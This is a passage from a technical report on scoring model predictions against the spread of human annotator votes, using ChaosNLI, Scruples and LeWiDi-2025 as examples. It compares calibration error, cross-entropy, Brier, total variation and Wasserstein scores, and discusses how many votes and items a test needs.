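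The argument holds only if a probability of 0.6 means that 60% of people gave that verdict. If it means a 60% chance that the model has picked the majority verdict, the oracle is underconfident, because its pick is always correct. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, accept that both readings are useful but argue that one set of probabilities can't serve for both. ECE is therefore a reasonable check on how well a model predicts the majority verdict, but a misleading check on how well it represents the way people's verdicts were divided.

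### Temperature scaling and the ChaosNLI test

The usual remedy for a high ECE is temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities with a single number, T. A classifier produces a raw score for each answer before converting the scores to probabilities, and temperature scaling divides all the scores by T first. With two answers, a probability of q becomes

q^(1/T) / (q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T))

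Raising T above 1 moves the probabilities towards an even split, and lowering it below 1 moves them towards certainty. With T at 2, model A's 0.99 becomes 0.91, B's 0.90 becomes 0.75, C's 0.60 becomes 0.55 and D's 0.45 becomes 0.47. No model's answer changes, so accuracy stays the same. A and B move closer to the crowd's 0.60, but C, which had matched it exactly, moves away.

Developers normally choose the temperature T by fitting the model's probabilities to a set of labelled items. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that if the model's answers match every label in that set, the best T is in effect zero, which makes the model completely certain. The oracle's answers match every label when the labels are majority verdicts. A T of 0.5 would turn its probability of 0.60 into 0.69, and a T of 0.1 would turn it into 0.98.

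Baan and colleagues tested their argument on ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues' language-inference dataset with 100 labels per item. They compared RoBERTa, the same model after temperature scaling, and the oracle on the roughly 1,500 items from one of ChaosNLI's source datasets.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, temperature-scaled | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
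| Share of items with the answers in the human order | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average difference in entropy | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average distance from the human distribution | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

By ECE, the oracle is the worst of the three and the temperature-scaled model is almost perfect. But scaling reduced the model's average distance from the human distribution only from 0.26 to 0.22. The scaled model's ECE of 0.03 is a best case, because Baan and colleagues chose the temperature using the test items.

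The oracle's error of 0.25 implies an average consensus level of 0.75, which happens to be almost the same as RoBERTa's accuracy of 0.74. Scaling brought the model's average confidence to within 0.03 of its accuracy, and so close to the average consensus level, but the individual predictions were still far off. Baan and colleagues found that scaling reduced the number of very bad predictions but also the number of nearly perfect ones, as happens to model C. Overall, the model went from being more certain than the annotators to being less certain.

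To judge whether a drop of 0.04 matters, they drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and treated the result as the prediction of a nearly ideal model. They did this twice and compared how the errors were distributed over the items. The total variation distance between the two error distributions was only 0.02. The distance between RoBERTa's error distribution and the first of these was 0.50 before scaling and still 0.45 after it.

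### Three replacement measures

The last three rows of the table list the measures that Baan and colleagues propose instead of ECE. Each compares the model with the votes on one item at a time, so none needs bins.

- The entropy calibration error subtracts the annotators' entropy from the model's. It shows whether the model is as undecided as the crowd, but not whether it leans the same way. A model that gives "wrong" 0.40 on the 60/40 item has no entropy error at all.
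- The ranking score is the share of items on which the model puts all the answers in the same order as the annotators. With only two answers it is the same as accuracy. It asks for more on Scruples, where there are five.
- The distribution calibration error is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. Baan and colleagues consider it the strictest and most informative of the three.

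### When majority labels make calibration worse

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, showed that temperature scaling can lower the ECE while making a model's confidence match annotators' labels less well. On an artificial dataset with two groups of clear items and one group that split 70/30, scaling to the majority labels cut the usual ECE from 3.25% to 1.11%. But the error measured against labels drawn at random from the annotators' distribution rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

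On ChaosNLI, scaling to majority labels reduced this second kind of error from 28% to 11% for one model and from 36% to 12% for another. Scaling to the vote shares reduced it to about 3% for both, and scaling to a single randomly chosen vote per item worked just as well. Bisharat and colleagues likewise found that scaling to majority labels reduced a model's distance from the five workers' votes, from 0.318 to 0.263.

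Scaling to majority labels brings a model's confidence roughly into line with its accuracy, which would explain these results. The models that were overconfident even about the majority verdict became less certain, which moved them closer to the distribution of human judgments. In the artificial dataset, the model's confidence was lower than its accuracy, so scaling made it more certain. The harm from scaling should therefore grow as models get better at picking the majority verdict on contested items.

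### From language inference to moral verdicts

ChaosNLI isn't about morals, but the oracle argument applies whenever annotators disagree and the answer key records only the majority verdict. Commenters split eight to seven on the Scruples story about a friend's affair, so an oracle would give the majority answer a probability of 0.53 and have an error of 0.47 on that item.

However, the size of the error on ChaosNLI doesn't generalize to moral datasets. ChaosNLI was built from items on which no more than three of the five original annotators had agreed, so disagreement is unusually common. The long forum posts in ETHICS have a consensus level of at least 0.95, so an oracle's ECE on them would be at most 0.05. It would be higher on Scruples, because that dataset includes the contested stories.

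The argument also assumes that the dissent is genuine. If the 40% had misread the story, the majority verdict would be correct, and an oracle that reported 0.60 would be giving it too low a probability. Baan and colleagues rely on the strict quality control behind ChaosNLI to rule this out. People misread moral stories too, but attentive readers who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether someone acted wrongly.

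### Clear items

The majority verdict loses little information on items where nearly all annotators agree, such as the long posts in ETHICS. When annotators split 99/1, the oracle's expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.01.

On these items, a near-certain prediction also matches the crowd's votes, but models trained on vote shares can fail to make one. Bisharat and colleagues found that their models fitted unanimous comments worst, because a model trained this way rarely gives any answer a probability close to 1.

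Accuracy can also reveal when a model scores well on a distributional measure only because it is undecided about everything. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared models with people's choices in moral dilemmas. Some small models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, had good cross-entropy scores although they agreed with people only 30% to 35% of the time. The study attributes their indecision to noise rather than a response to hard dilemmas. High agreement, in turn, did not guarantee that a model's probabilities matched the human proportions.

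With vote counts, a tester can measure accuracy only on items with a consensus level of at least 0.9, meaning that at least 90% of annotators chose the majority label. A model that often fails on these items often disagrees with nearly all the annotators.

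## Scoring against the full distribution of votes

A tester who has the vote counts can compare a model's probabilities with the share of annotators who gave each answer. The formulas for doing this all give a perfect match the best score, but they differ in how heavily they penalize each kind of mistake. Some also stop favouring the crowd's true proportions when an item has only a few votes.

### Four scores for one item

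Let p_j be the share of annotators who gave answer j, and q_j the probability the model gave it. Cross-entropy charges each vote the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that answer, then averages over the votes:

cross-entropy = −Σ p_j ln q_j

On the 60/40 item, model C's loss is 0.511 for each "wrong" vote and 0.916 for each "not wrong" vote, so its average loss is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.673. Model A's loss is almost zero for each "wrong" vote but 4.61 for each "not wrong" vote, because it gave "not wrong" a probability of only 0.01. Its average loss is 1.85.

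Model C matches the crowd exactly and still pays 0.673, which is the crowd's entropy. No model can pay less. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence subtracts this minimum, so that a perfect match scores zero:

KL = Σ p_j ln (p_j / q_j) = cross-entropy − entropy

The crowd's entropy is the same for every model, so the two measures rank models identically on any given set of items.

The Brier score adds up squared differences. Its original form compares a forecast with a single outcome. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) gives the version for vote shares:

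Brier = Σ (q_j − p_j)²

Total variation distance uses absolute differences and halves the sum:

TV = ½ × Σ |q_j − p_j|

Without the one half, the total variation distance is called the Manhattan distance. Kurniawan and colleagues subtract the total variation distance from 1 to get "soft accuracy", which can be read as the proportion of the crowd's judgments that the model predicted correctly. Model D's soft accuracy on the 60/40 item is 0.85.

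| Model | Probability of "wrong" | Cross-entropy | KL | Brier | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 1.848 | 1.175 | 0.304 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.311 | 0.180 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.718 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.15 |

The four measures rank the models in the same order here, but the gaps between models vary greatly by measure. Model A's error is 2.6 times model D's by total variation, about 7 times by the Brier score and 26 times by KL. The Brier score squares errors, which makes large ones count for more, and KL uses a logarithm, whose magnitude grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. If a model gives zero probability to an answer that even one annotator chose, the cross-entropy is infinite. For this reason, Lourie and colleagues could not report a cross-entropy for a baseline that put all its probability on one verdict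 per story.

### A better score on the wrong side of the majority

Model D sides with the minority, yet it beats A and B, which side with the majority, on every measure in the table.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the score is for. D is more useful for predicting how people will react to an action, because it is closer to the crowd's split. But if the goal is a single verdict that most people would accept, B is more useful, and a score that ranks D higher is misleading.

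The problem is confined to close items. If the crowd had split 90/10 and the models had given the same probabilities, their cross-entropies would be 0.47 for A, 0.33 for B, 0.55 for C and 0.78 for D, which puts D last. Under total variation, a model on the wrong side of a two-answer item is off by more than p − 0.5, where p is the consensus level. A model on the right side is off by at most the larger of p − 0.5 and 1 − p. Once three quarters of annotators agree, every model on the majority's side has a smaller distance than every model on the other side. Cross-entropy gives no such guarantee, because however few the dissenting votes, a model on the majority's side can still score worse than one on the other side if it is close enough to certain.

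### Graded answers

All four measures treat the answers as unordered categories. That suits "wrong" and "not wrong", but it ignores the order of the ratings when annotators rate wrongness on a scale, as in Kirgis's study of moral foundations. Suppose every annotator gives an action 4 out of 5. One model puts all its probability on 5 and another puts all of it on 1. Both have the maximum total variation distance of 1 from the annotators' ratings, although the first model is off by only one point.

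The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, takes the order into account. It is the least amount of work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the number of steps it moves. On a scale with equal steps, it can be computed from running totals:

W = Σ_k |Q_k − P_k|

Here P_k is the share of annotators who chose grade k or lower, and Q_k is the probability the model gave to those grades. The first model's distance is 1 and the second's is 3. With only two answers, one step apart, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance.

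Its maximum depends on the length of the scale. It is 4 on a five-point scale and 10 on an eleven-point one. Leonardelli and colleagues point out that scores from different datasets therefore can't be compared directly.

### Proper scoring rules

These measures compare the model with the available votes, but the tester usually wants to know how well the model predicts the community those votes came from. The tester can check whether a scoring rule encourages a model to report that community's true proportions. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution the observation is drawn from, and strictly proper if every other report, whether exaggerated or overcautious, has a worse expected score.

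Cross-entropy passes this check. Suppose an item has a single vote, from a randomly chosen annotator who answers "wrong" with probability p, and the model gives "wrong" a probability of q. The expected cross-entropy is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Its slope with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. The expected Brier score is 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q², with a slope of 4(q − p), so it is also lowest when q = p.

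Total variation fails. Its distance from a "wrong" vote is 1 − q, and from a "not wrong" vote it is q, so the expected distance is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p − q(2p − 1)

This distance is the chance that an answer sampled from the model differs from the annotator's, so a model scores best by reporting full certainty in the majority verdict, as it does when a tester scores answers one at a time. On an item that 60% of annotators judge "wrong", a model that reports 0.60 for "wrong" has an expected distance of 0.48, while one that reports 1.00 has an expected distance of 0.40.

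### Distances with only a few votes

More votes reduce this distortion but don't always remove it. If K of n annotators answer "wrong", the total variation distance is |q − K/n|. Its average is smallest when q is the median of K/n, which often differs from p when there are few votes. The average squared distance is smallest when q is the mean of K/n, which is always p.

If 70% of a crowd would vote "wrong", a random sample of five votes will include at least four for "wrong" 53% of the time. The median share in such samples is therefore 0.80, and a model that reports 0.80 has the lowest expected total variation distance from the sample. Its expected distance is 0.167, compared with 0.173 for a model that reports the true share of 0.70.

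The same calculation gives the best report for other crowds and other numbers of votes.

| True split | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 8 votes | 10 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 70/30 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 80/20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 90/10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The distortion usually favours overconfidence, but with three votes from a 70/30 crowd, the best-scoring report is slightly too low. The table's last column shows no distortion because ten votes can reproduce each of these four splits exactly. With ten votes from a 75/25 crowd, a report of 0.80 would still have a better expected score than an accurate report of 0.75. Testing on more items doesn't remove the distortion, because misreporting improves the expected score on each item.

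Cross-entropy and the Brier score have no such problem. Cross-entropy is an average over votes, so its expected value is the same for one vote as for a hundred. For the squared difference,

expected (q − K/n)² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

The last term is sampling noise, which keeps even a perfect model from scoring zero. It is the same for every model, so the best report is always p.

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have proved more general versions of these results. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, call a measure k-proper if the true distribution has the best expected score when there are k observations. They prove that any divergence derived from a proper scoring rule, including KL and the Brier score, is k-proper for every k. The Wasserstein distance generally is not. In one of their examples, a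 single observation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A forecast that puts all its probability on the midpoint has an expected distance of 1/4, while the true distribution has a worse one, 1/3. In their simulations, forecasts narrower than the true distribution still scored better than it did with up to 25 observations.

*The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) covers the case of two possible answers, where the Wasserstein and total variation distances are the same. It proves that for any number of votes, there is some divided crowd for which a completely certain model gets the lowest expected distance. The 90/10 crowd with five votes in the table above is an example. With more votes, the crowd has to be more lopsided for this to happen.

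Both papers recommend the same replacement for graded scales. The Cramér distance squares the gaps between the running totals before adding them:

Cramér = Σ_k (Q_k − P_k)²

Like the Wasserstein distance, the Cramér distance penalizes a near miss less than a large one. On average, it is lowest when the predicted distribution matches the true one, however many votes are collected. Bellemare and colleagues trained networks to predict the year a song was written. The network trained on the Cramér distance had a lower Wasserstein distance than the one trained on the Wasserstein distance itself.

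### Why LeWiDi-2025 gave up cross-entropy

The early editions of the Learning With Disagreements competition scored predicted distributions with cross-entropy. For the third edition, in 2025, Leonardelli and colleagues replaced it with the Manhattan distance for irony detection and language inference, and with the Wasserstein distance for sarcasm and paraphrase, which annotators had rated on graded scales.

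They cite Rizzi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties and that the Manhattan and Euclidean distances suit two-answer tasks better. Under cross-entropy, a perfect prediction scores 0.673 on the 60/40 example and 0.325 on a 90/10 item, so a score alone doesn't show how close a model came. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so a few mistakes made with near certainty can dominate an average over thousands of items. With either distance, a perfect prediction scores zero. After the competition, the organisers judged the distances "intuitive and robust".

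The Brier score has these advantages too. It is zero for a perfect match, can't exceed 2, and is proper. The Euclidean distance is the square root of an item's Brier score, and it is not proper. With two answers, it equals the total variation distance multiplied by √2, so it has the same distortion when votes are few.

Items in all four datasets had few votes. Posts in the irony dataset had about five each, and most items in the others had four to six. The PromotionGo team trained its irony model to minimise the Manhattan distance directly and tied for first place. Training on this distance pulls predictions towards the median vote share instead of the mean, so the model may have placed well partly by learning this distortion. With five votes from a crowd split 70/30, predicting 0.80 instead of 0.70 lowers the expected Manhattan distance by about 0.011. The top three scores on the irony dataset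 were 0.422, 0.428 and 0.439, so an advantage of that size could reorder close competitors. The advantage would be smaller over a whole dataset, because for many splits a model gains nothing by overstating the majority share.

The objection assumes that the votes are a sample from a larger population. That fits Scruples, whose commenters represent a whole forum. It fits the competition's paraphrase dataset less well, because the same four people rated every item and the systems had seen their earlier ratings. If the aim is to predict how those four will answer, their votes are the target itself, and the distance between the predicted and actual distributions is a fair measure of error. The three leading systems predicted each annotator's answer separately and then combined the predictions into a distribution.

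*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these systems. Its models often predicted unanimity on items that looked simple but had divided the annotators. In one such item, a post recalls the old coins of India and somebody replies, "How old are you?" More than half the annotators thought the reply was ironic, though the post gives no obvious reason for irony.

### Entropy correlation

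A model can also be scored by entropy correlation, which measures how well it identifies the items that divide people. For each item, the tester computes the entropy of the votes and the entropy of the model's probabilities, then takes the correlation between the two over the whole test. A score of 1 means the model's uncertainty rises and falls exactly in line with the disagreement among voters.

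Like the entropy calibration error that Baan and colleagues proposed, entropy correlation does not reflect which answer the annotators favor. It also does not reflect the model's overall level of confidence, since a model can be far too confident on every item and still be least confident on the items that divide annotators most. Entropy correlation therefore works better alongside a proper score than as a replacement for one.

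### How the target changes the ranking

The choice between a majority and a distributional target can determine which of two models looks better. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained versions of the same language model on ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per item. One version learned from the majority verdicts and another from the vote shares. Kohli averaged each version's results on 467 held-out items over five training runs.

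| Measure | Trained on majority verdicts | Trained on vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.136 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.118 | 0.079 |
| Entropy correlation (higher is better) | 0.487 | 0.643 |

The majority-trained version scores much better on expected calibration error, which treats the majority verdict as the right answer, but clearly worse on every measure that uses the vote shares. The two versions differ in accuracy by only 0.009, which is not statistically significant.

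The KL comparison somewhat favours the version trained on vote shares, because that version was trained to minimise KL. Kohli therefore also reports the Brier score and entropy correlation, which neither version was trained on. When Kohli trained on the votes of 80 annotators and tested on those of the other 20, the version trained on vote shares still scored better. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) also reports that models trained on majority labels score substantially worse than models trained on soft labels under two proper scoring rules.

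Lourie and colleagues made a similar comparison on moral verdicts. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the Scruples stories in four ways. The first used the majority verdict, and the second used the vote shares, with every story counting equally. The third used the raw counts, treating each vote as a separate training example. The fourth used the counts too, but replaced the model's last layer with a Dirichlet layer, which outputs a range of vote splits instead of a single one.

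| Trained on | BERT, macro F1 | BERT, cross-entropy | RoBERTa, macro F1 | RoBERTa, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | 0.218 | 1.081 | 0.278 | 1.043 |
| Vote shares | 0.212 | 1.053 | 0.346 | 1.027 |
| Vote counts | 0.235 | 1.074 | 0.239 | 1.045 |
| Vote counts, Dirichlet layer | 0.232 | 1.059 | 0.296 | 1.027 |

Of the four versions of BERT, the one trained on vote shares has the best cross-entropy, meaning it predicts the crowd's split most closely, but the worst macro F1. Someone choosing by F1 would therefore reject it. For RoBERTa, training on vote shares comes first or ties for first on both measures, so the two targets don't always conflict.

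Training on raw counts worked poorly for RoBERTa. Lourie and colleagues suggest this is because stories with thousands more votes than others dominate the training. The Dilemmas in Scruples support this explanation. Every pair of actions there has the same number of votes, and RoBERTa reaches a cross-entropy of 0.570 with all three methods that use the full votes, compared with 0.578 for majority training.

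The Dilemmas also give a rough idea of how much these scores vary by chance. Each dilemma has the same number of votes, so training on counts is mathematically the same as training on shares, yet BERT's cross-entropies were 0.598 and 0.594. A gap of 0.004 is therefore too small to interpret. The improvements over majority training on the stories, 0.028 for BERT and 0.016 for RoBERTa, are several times larger but still modest, given that an even guess over the five verdicts scores 1.609.

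Scoring against the vote distribution can also reveal improvements that don't appear in scores against the majority label. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) trained models to detect arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion in 1,482 tweets about vaccines and immigration, each with five votes. Every fine-tuned model had an F1 of about 0.67, regardless of the amount of data or type of label. A model that predicted how many of the five annotators would find such an argument matched the others on F1 and did better on every measure of the vote distribution's shape.

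When the measures disagree, there is little evidence about which to trust. Kurniawan and colleagues showed expert annotators pairs of predicted distributions and asked which they preferred. One of the researchers' own overlap measures, from the same family as soft accuracy, agreed best with the experts' choices. But the correlation was modest, and people may prefer a prediction for reasons that have little to do with its usefulness.

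### The reward for hedging

A model can score well against the distribution of votes by being indecisive. Suppose a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.50 on every item without reading any of them. On a test made only of 60/40 items, its total variation distance is 0.10 and its cross-entropy is 0.693, close to the minimum of 0.673. It beats A, B and D. On a 95/5 item, its distance is 0.45 and its cross-entropy is still 0.693, but the minimum is 0.199.

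Under any proper scoring rule, a model that predicts an even split on every item can score well on contested items. Such a rule gives the best expected score to the true split, but an even split is close to the true one on every contested item. A test that includes only contested items therefore can't show whether a model can tell contested items from clear ones or predicts an even split for everything.

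Kohli measured the effect with label smoothing, a training method that needs no extra votes. It takes some probability from the majority answer and spreads it evenly over all the answers. With K answers and a smoothing strength of α, the majority answer's target becomes 1 − α + α/K and every other answer's target becomes α/K. For language inference, which has three answers, a strength of 0.5 gives the majority answer 0.67 and the other two 0.17 each. The method smooths every item by the same amount, whether or not its annotators agreed.

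Kohli then divided the test items into three groups by the entropy of their votes and computed the KL divergence in each.

| Trained on | Clear items | Middle group | Ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothed majority verdict, strength 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothed majority verdict, strength 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Vote shares | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

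On ambiguous items, the heavily smoothed model has the lowest divergence, 0.143, compared with 0.167 for the model trained on real vote shares. It had no information about which items were ambiguous, but it spread its probability widely on every item, and the annotators' votes on those items were also widely spread. On clear items, its divergence is 0.265, more than twice the 0.121 of the model trained on vote shares.

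A fair comparison needs both columns. If a moral test contained only disputed forum posts, like those in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, scoring it this way would favour the heavily smoothed model. Including clear cases and reporting them separately would show how much worse that model does on them.

### Calibration and resolution

The Brier score can be split into parts that distinguish hedging from real knowledge of the items. The tester sorts a model's predictions for each answer into bins by probability, as for expected calibration error, but compares each bin with the average vote share instead of the majority verdict:

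Brier ≈ calibration error − resolution + spread

Calibration error measures how far the predictions in each bin are from that bin's average vote share. Resolution measures how much the average vote share differs between bins, so it is high when the model gives different probabilities to items that people judged differently. Spread measures how much the vote shares vary over the whole test, so it is the same for every model.

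Suppose the votes split 90/10 on half the items in a test and 60/40 on the other half, with "wrong" always the majority answer. The spread is 0.045. One model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.75 on every item. This matches the average vote share, so its calibration error is zero. Its resolution is also zero, because it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of item, and its Brier score is 0.045. Another model gives "wrong" a probability of 1.0 on the 90/10 items and 0.8 on the 60/40 items. It has the maximum resolution of 0.045, but it is too confident on both kinds of item, so its calibration error is 0.050. Its Brier score is also 0.050.

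The first model scores better, but the second is more useful because a developer could make its predictions perfect by mapping 1.0 to 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.6. Remapping can't help the first model, because it gives the same probability to both kinds of item.

Kohli's three main training methods show the same difference.

| Trained on | Calibration error | Resolution | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | 0.033 | 0.160 | 0.247 |
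| Smoothed majority verdict, strength 0.3 | 0.012 | 0.161 | 0.247 |
| Vote shares | 0.005 | 0.171 | 0.247 |

Smoothing removes most of the calibration error but leaves resolution almost unchanged, while training on vote shares improves both. Kohli emphasises the gain in resolution, since only real votes can provide it. But calibration contributes 0.028 of the improvement in Brier score over majority training, and resolution contributes 0.011. Smoothing achieves three quarters of the calibration gain without using vote shares.

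A model can also gain resolution in this sense without recognising disputes, by separating items that nearly everyone puts in one category from items that nearly everyone puts in another. Majority training already teaches this, which may explain why the three resolution figures are so similar. Entropy correlation measures only the ability to recognise disputes, and it differs much more between the training methods. It was 0.643 with vote shares, but between 0.446 and 0.489 at all five smoothing strengths that Kohli tried, about the same as with majority training.

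A simple safeguard is to score a baseline that predicts the same distribution for every item and therefore has no resolution. LeWiDi-2025 included a baseline that always predicted the most frequent distribution in the training data. Its Manhattan distance on the irony dataset was 0.518, and two submitted systems did worse, at 0.540 and 0.551.

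## How many votes are needed and how high a score can go

These scores compare a model with the votes researchers happened to collect. If other members of the same community had voted, the scores would have been different. More votes per item reduce this chance variation. The number of votes also limits how well any model can score, because even a model that predicted the community's true split of opinion exactly couldn't predict which members would vote.

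### Errors in small samples

Suppose 60% of a community would call an action wrong, and eight randomly chosen members (the median number in Scruples) vote on it. The binomial formula used for the ETHICS panels gives a 59% chance that most of the eight answer "wrong", a 23% chance of a tie and a 17% chance that most answer "not wrong".

The share of "wrong" votes is imprecise too. Its standard error, which measures how far a sample's share typically falls from the true one, is

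√(p(1 − p) / n)

For eight votes this is 0.17, so a sample share of 0.45 or 0.75 would be unremarkable.

| Votes | 60/40 crowd: true majority | Tie | Wrong majority | Standard error of the share | 80/20 crowd: true majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | – | 35% | 0.28 | 90% |
| 5 | 68% | – | 32% | 0.22 | 94% |
| 8 | 59% | 23% | 17% | 0.17 | 94% |
| 20 | 76% | 12% | 13% | 0.11 | 99.7% |
| 50 | 90% | 4% | 6% | 0.07 | over 99.9% |
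| 100 | 97% | 1% | 2% | 0.05 | over 99.9% |

Five votes are usually enough to identify the majority view when people split 80/20. For a 95% chance of identifying it, a tester needs about 65 votes when the split is 60/40, about 270 at 55/45 and almost 7,000 at 51/49, so no realistic panel can establish the majority verdict on the closest items. Vote shares are easier to estimate on such items because the standard error with n votes is never more than 0.5/√n, although halving that error takes four times as many votes.

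Errors in the answer key lower the best possible score. If people split 60/40 on every item and the key is based on five votes per item, a model that gave the true majority verdict each time would match the key only 68% of the time. A model that reported the true share of 0.60 would have an average total variation distance of 0.14 from the shares observed in eight votes, and 0.04 from those observed in a hundred. Distances therefore aren't directly comparable between tests that use different numbers of votes.

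Small samples also make people look more united than they are. A crowd split 60/40 has an entropy of 0.673 nats (a unit based on natural logarithms), but the average entropy of five votes from it is 0.556, and of eight votes 0.605. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in real data in *In the Eye of the Beholder*. They collected five votes on each of 225 language-inference items, then recalculated the entropy with one vote left out, which makes an item look unanimous if that vote was the only dissent. The average fell from 0.468 to 0.430 bits (a unit based on logarithms to base 2).

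### Annotators needed for training and testing

Kohli measured how many votes per item a model needs in training. ChaosNLI has 100 votes per item. Kohli drew a random subset of 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 votes for each of 2,179 training items, trained a model on the resulting vote shares, and tested it on other items against all 100 votes. Each subset size had 25 training runs, which paired each of five random starts for the model with each of five draws of votes. The table shows the improvement over majority-label training as a percentage of the improvement from training on all 100 votes.

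| Votes per training item | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Ten votes capture most of the improvement in KL divergence, but ranking items by how much they divide people takes 20 to 50. According to Kohli, this is because KL depends mostly on the share of the most common answer, which a few votes estimate well, while entropy also depends on the smaller shares. The entropy of three votes had a correlation of 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, rising to 0.74 with ten votes and 0.85 with twenty.

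For building a test, these three correlations are more useful than the training results. Training can average out errors over thousands of items, so ten votes per item may be enough for training but too few for testing. A model that reproduced the 100-vote entropies exactly would have an entropy correlation of about 0.44 on a test with three votes per item and about 0.74 on a test with ten. An observed correlation of 0.60 would be close to the maximum on the ten-vote test but far from it on a 100-vote test.

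Kohli subsampled only the training votes. The items used to decide when to stop training kept all 100 votes, so a project with ten votes throughout might gain less than the table shows. Kohli repeated the experiment on DICES-990, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated safe or unsafe. Three votes captured 90% of the KL improvement and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation, and twenty votes captured 97% and 90%, respectively. Neither dataset contains moral verdicts. Scruples has five classes, some of them rare, so estimating its smaller shares may take more votes.

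A simple correction can make up for some of the missing votes. Kohli added a third of an imaginary vote to each of the three answers before calculating the shares, so that no answer had a share of zero. With ten real votes, the KL divergence was then 0.137, almost the same as the 0.136 with 100 votes. The entropy correlation was still lower, at 0.617 compared with 0.640. Too large a correction makes the divergence worse. With only three real votes, adding a whole vote to each answer raised it from 0.160 to 0.209.

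### More items or more votes per item

Kohli kept the set of items fixed, but a tester with a limited budget has to choose between more items and more votes on each. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* compares this choice to judging a restaurant by asking either 1,000 people to try one meal each or 20 people to try the same 50 meals.

For cross-entropy and the Brier score, a short calculation favours more items. Suppose a tester compares two models by their average difference in score over N items with n independent votes each. The variance of that average is

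(V_items + V_votes / n) / N

where V_items is the variation in the true difference from item to item, and V_votes is the variation from vote to vote on the same item. If the total number of votes is fixed at B = N × n, the variance becomes (n × V_items + V_votes) / B, which is smallest when n = 1. One vote on each of 1,000 items gives a more precise comparison than ten votes on each of 100.

Writing items also costs money. If an item costs as much as c votes, the best number of votes per item is √(c × V_votes / V_items). If c is 25 and the variances are equal, that is five votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a related result by Dorner and Hardt, who found that, under particular assumptions about comparing two models, it can be better to label new items than to relabel old ones when the budget is large.

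The calculation doesn't carry over to total variation distance or entropy correlation, because having few votes per item distorts both. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied the trade-off between more items and more votes per item for a range of measures. According to the summary in a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), adding votes per item made comparisons more reliable than adding items did on five datasets, and about 1,000 votes in total were enough if each item had more than ten.

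The follow-up used real ratings to simulate pairs of models. One simulated model answered like a fresh sample of raters. The other did too, but the researchers randomly changed 30% of its answers. They then looked for the fewest votes they needed to show with a statistical test that the first model was better. On 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety, a measure of the average difference in vote shares needed 1,000 votes, with the best result at 100 per item. Accuracy against the majority needed 5,000, with the best result at 40 per item. On a set of social media comments rated for toxicity, accuracy did best with a single vote per item.

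At 100 votes per conversation, a thousand votes cover only ten conversations. That can be enough to detect random errors, which affect every kind of conversation equally. But a real model might misjudge only certain disputes, such as those about money within a family, and ten conversations could easily include none of them. A moral test needs enough items to represent the situations it claims to cover, even if fewer would give a statistically significant result.

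The same people usually vote on many items, which adds another source of error. Someone who is strict about one comment will probably be strict about the next, so their votes aren't fully independent. In the toxicity data, each group of raters labelled a batch of 20 comments. When Pandita and colleagues kept these groups together in the simulation, the number of votes needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The vote counts in Scruples don't show which commenters judged several stories, so a tester can't correct for this from the counts alone.

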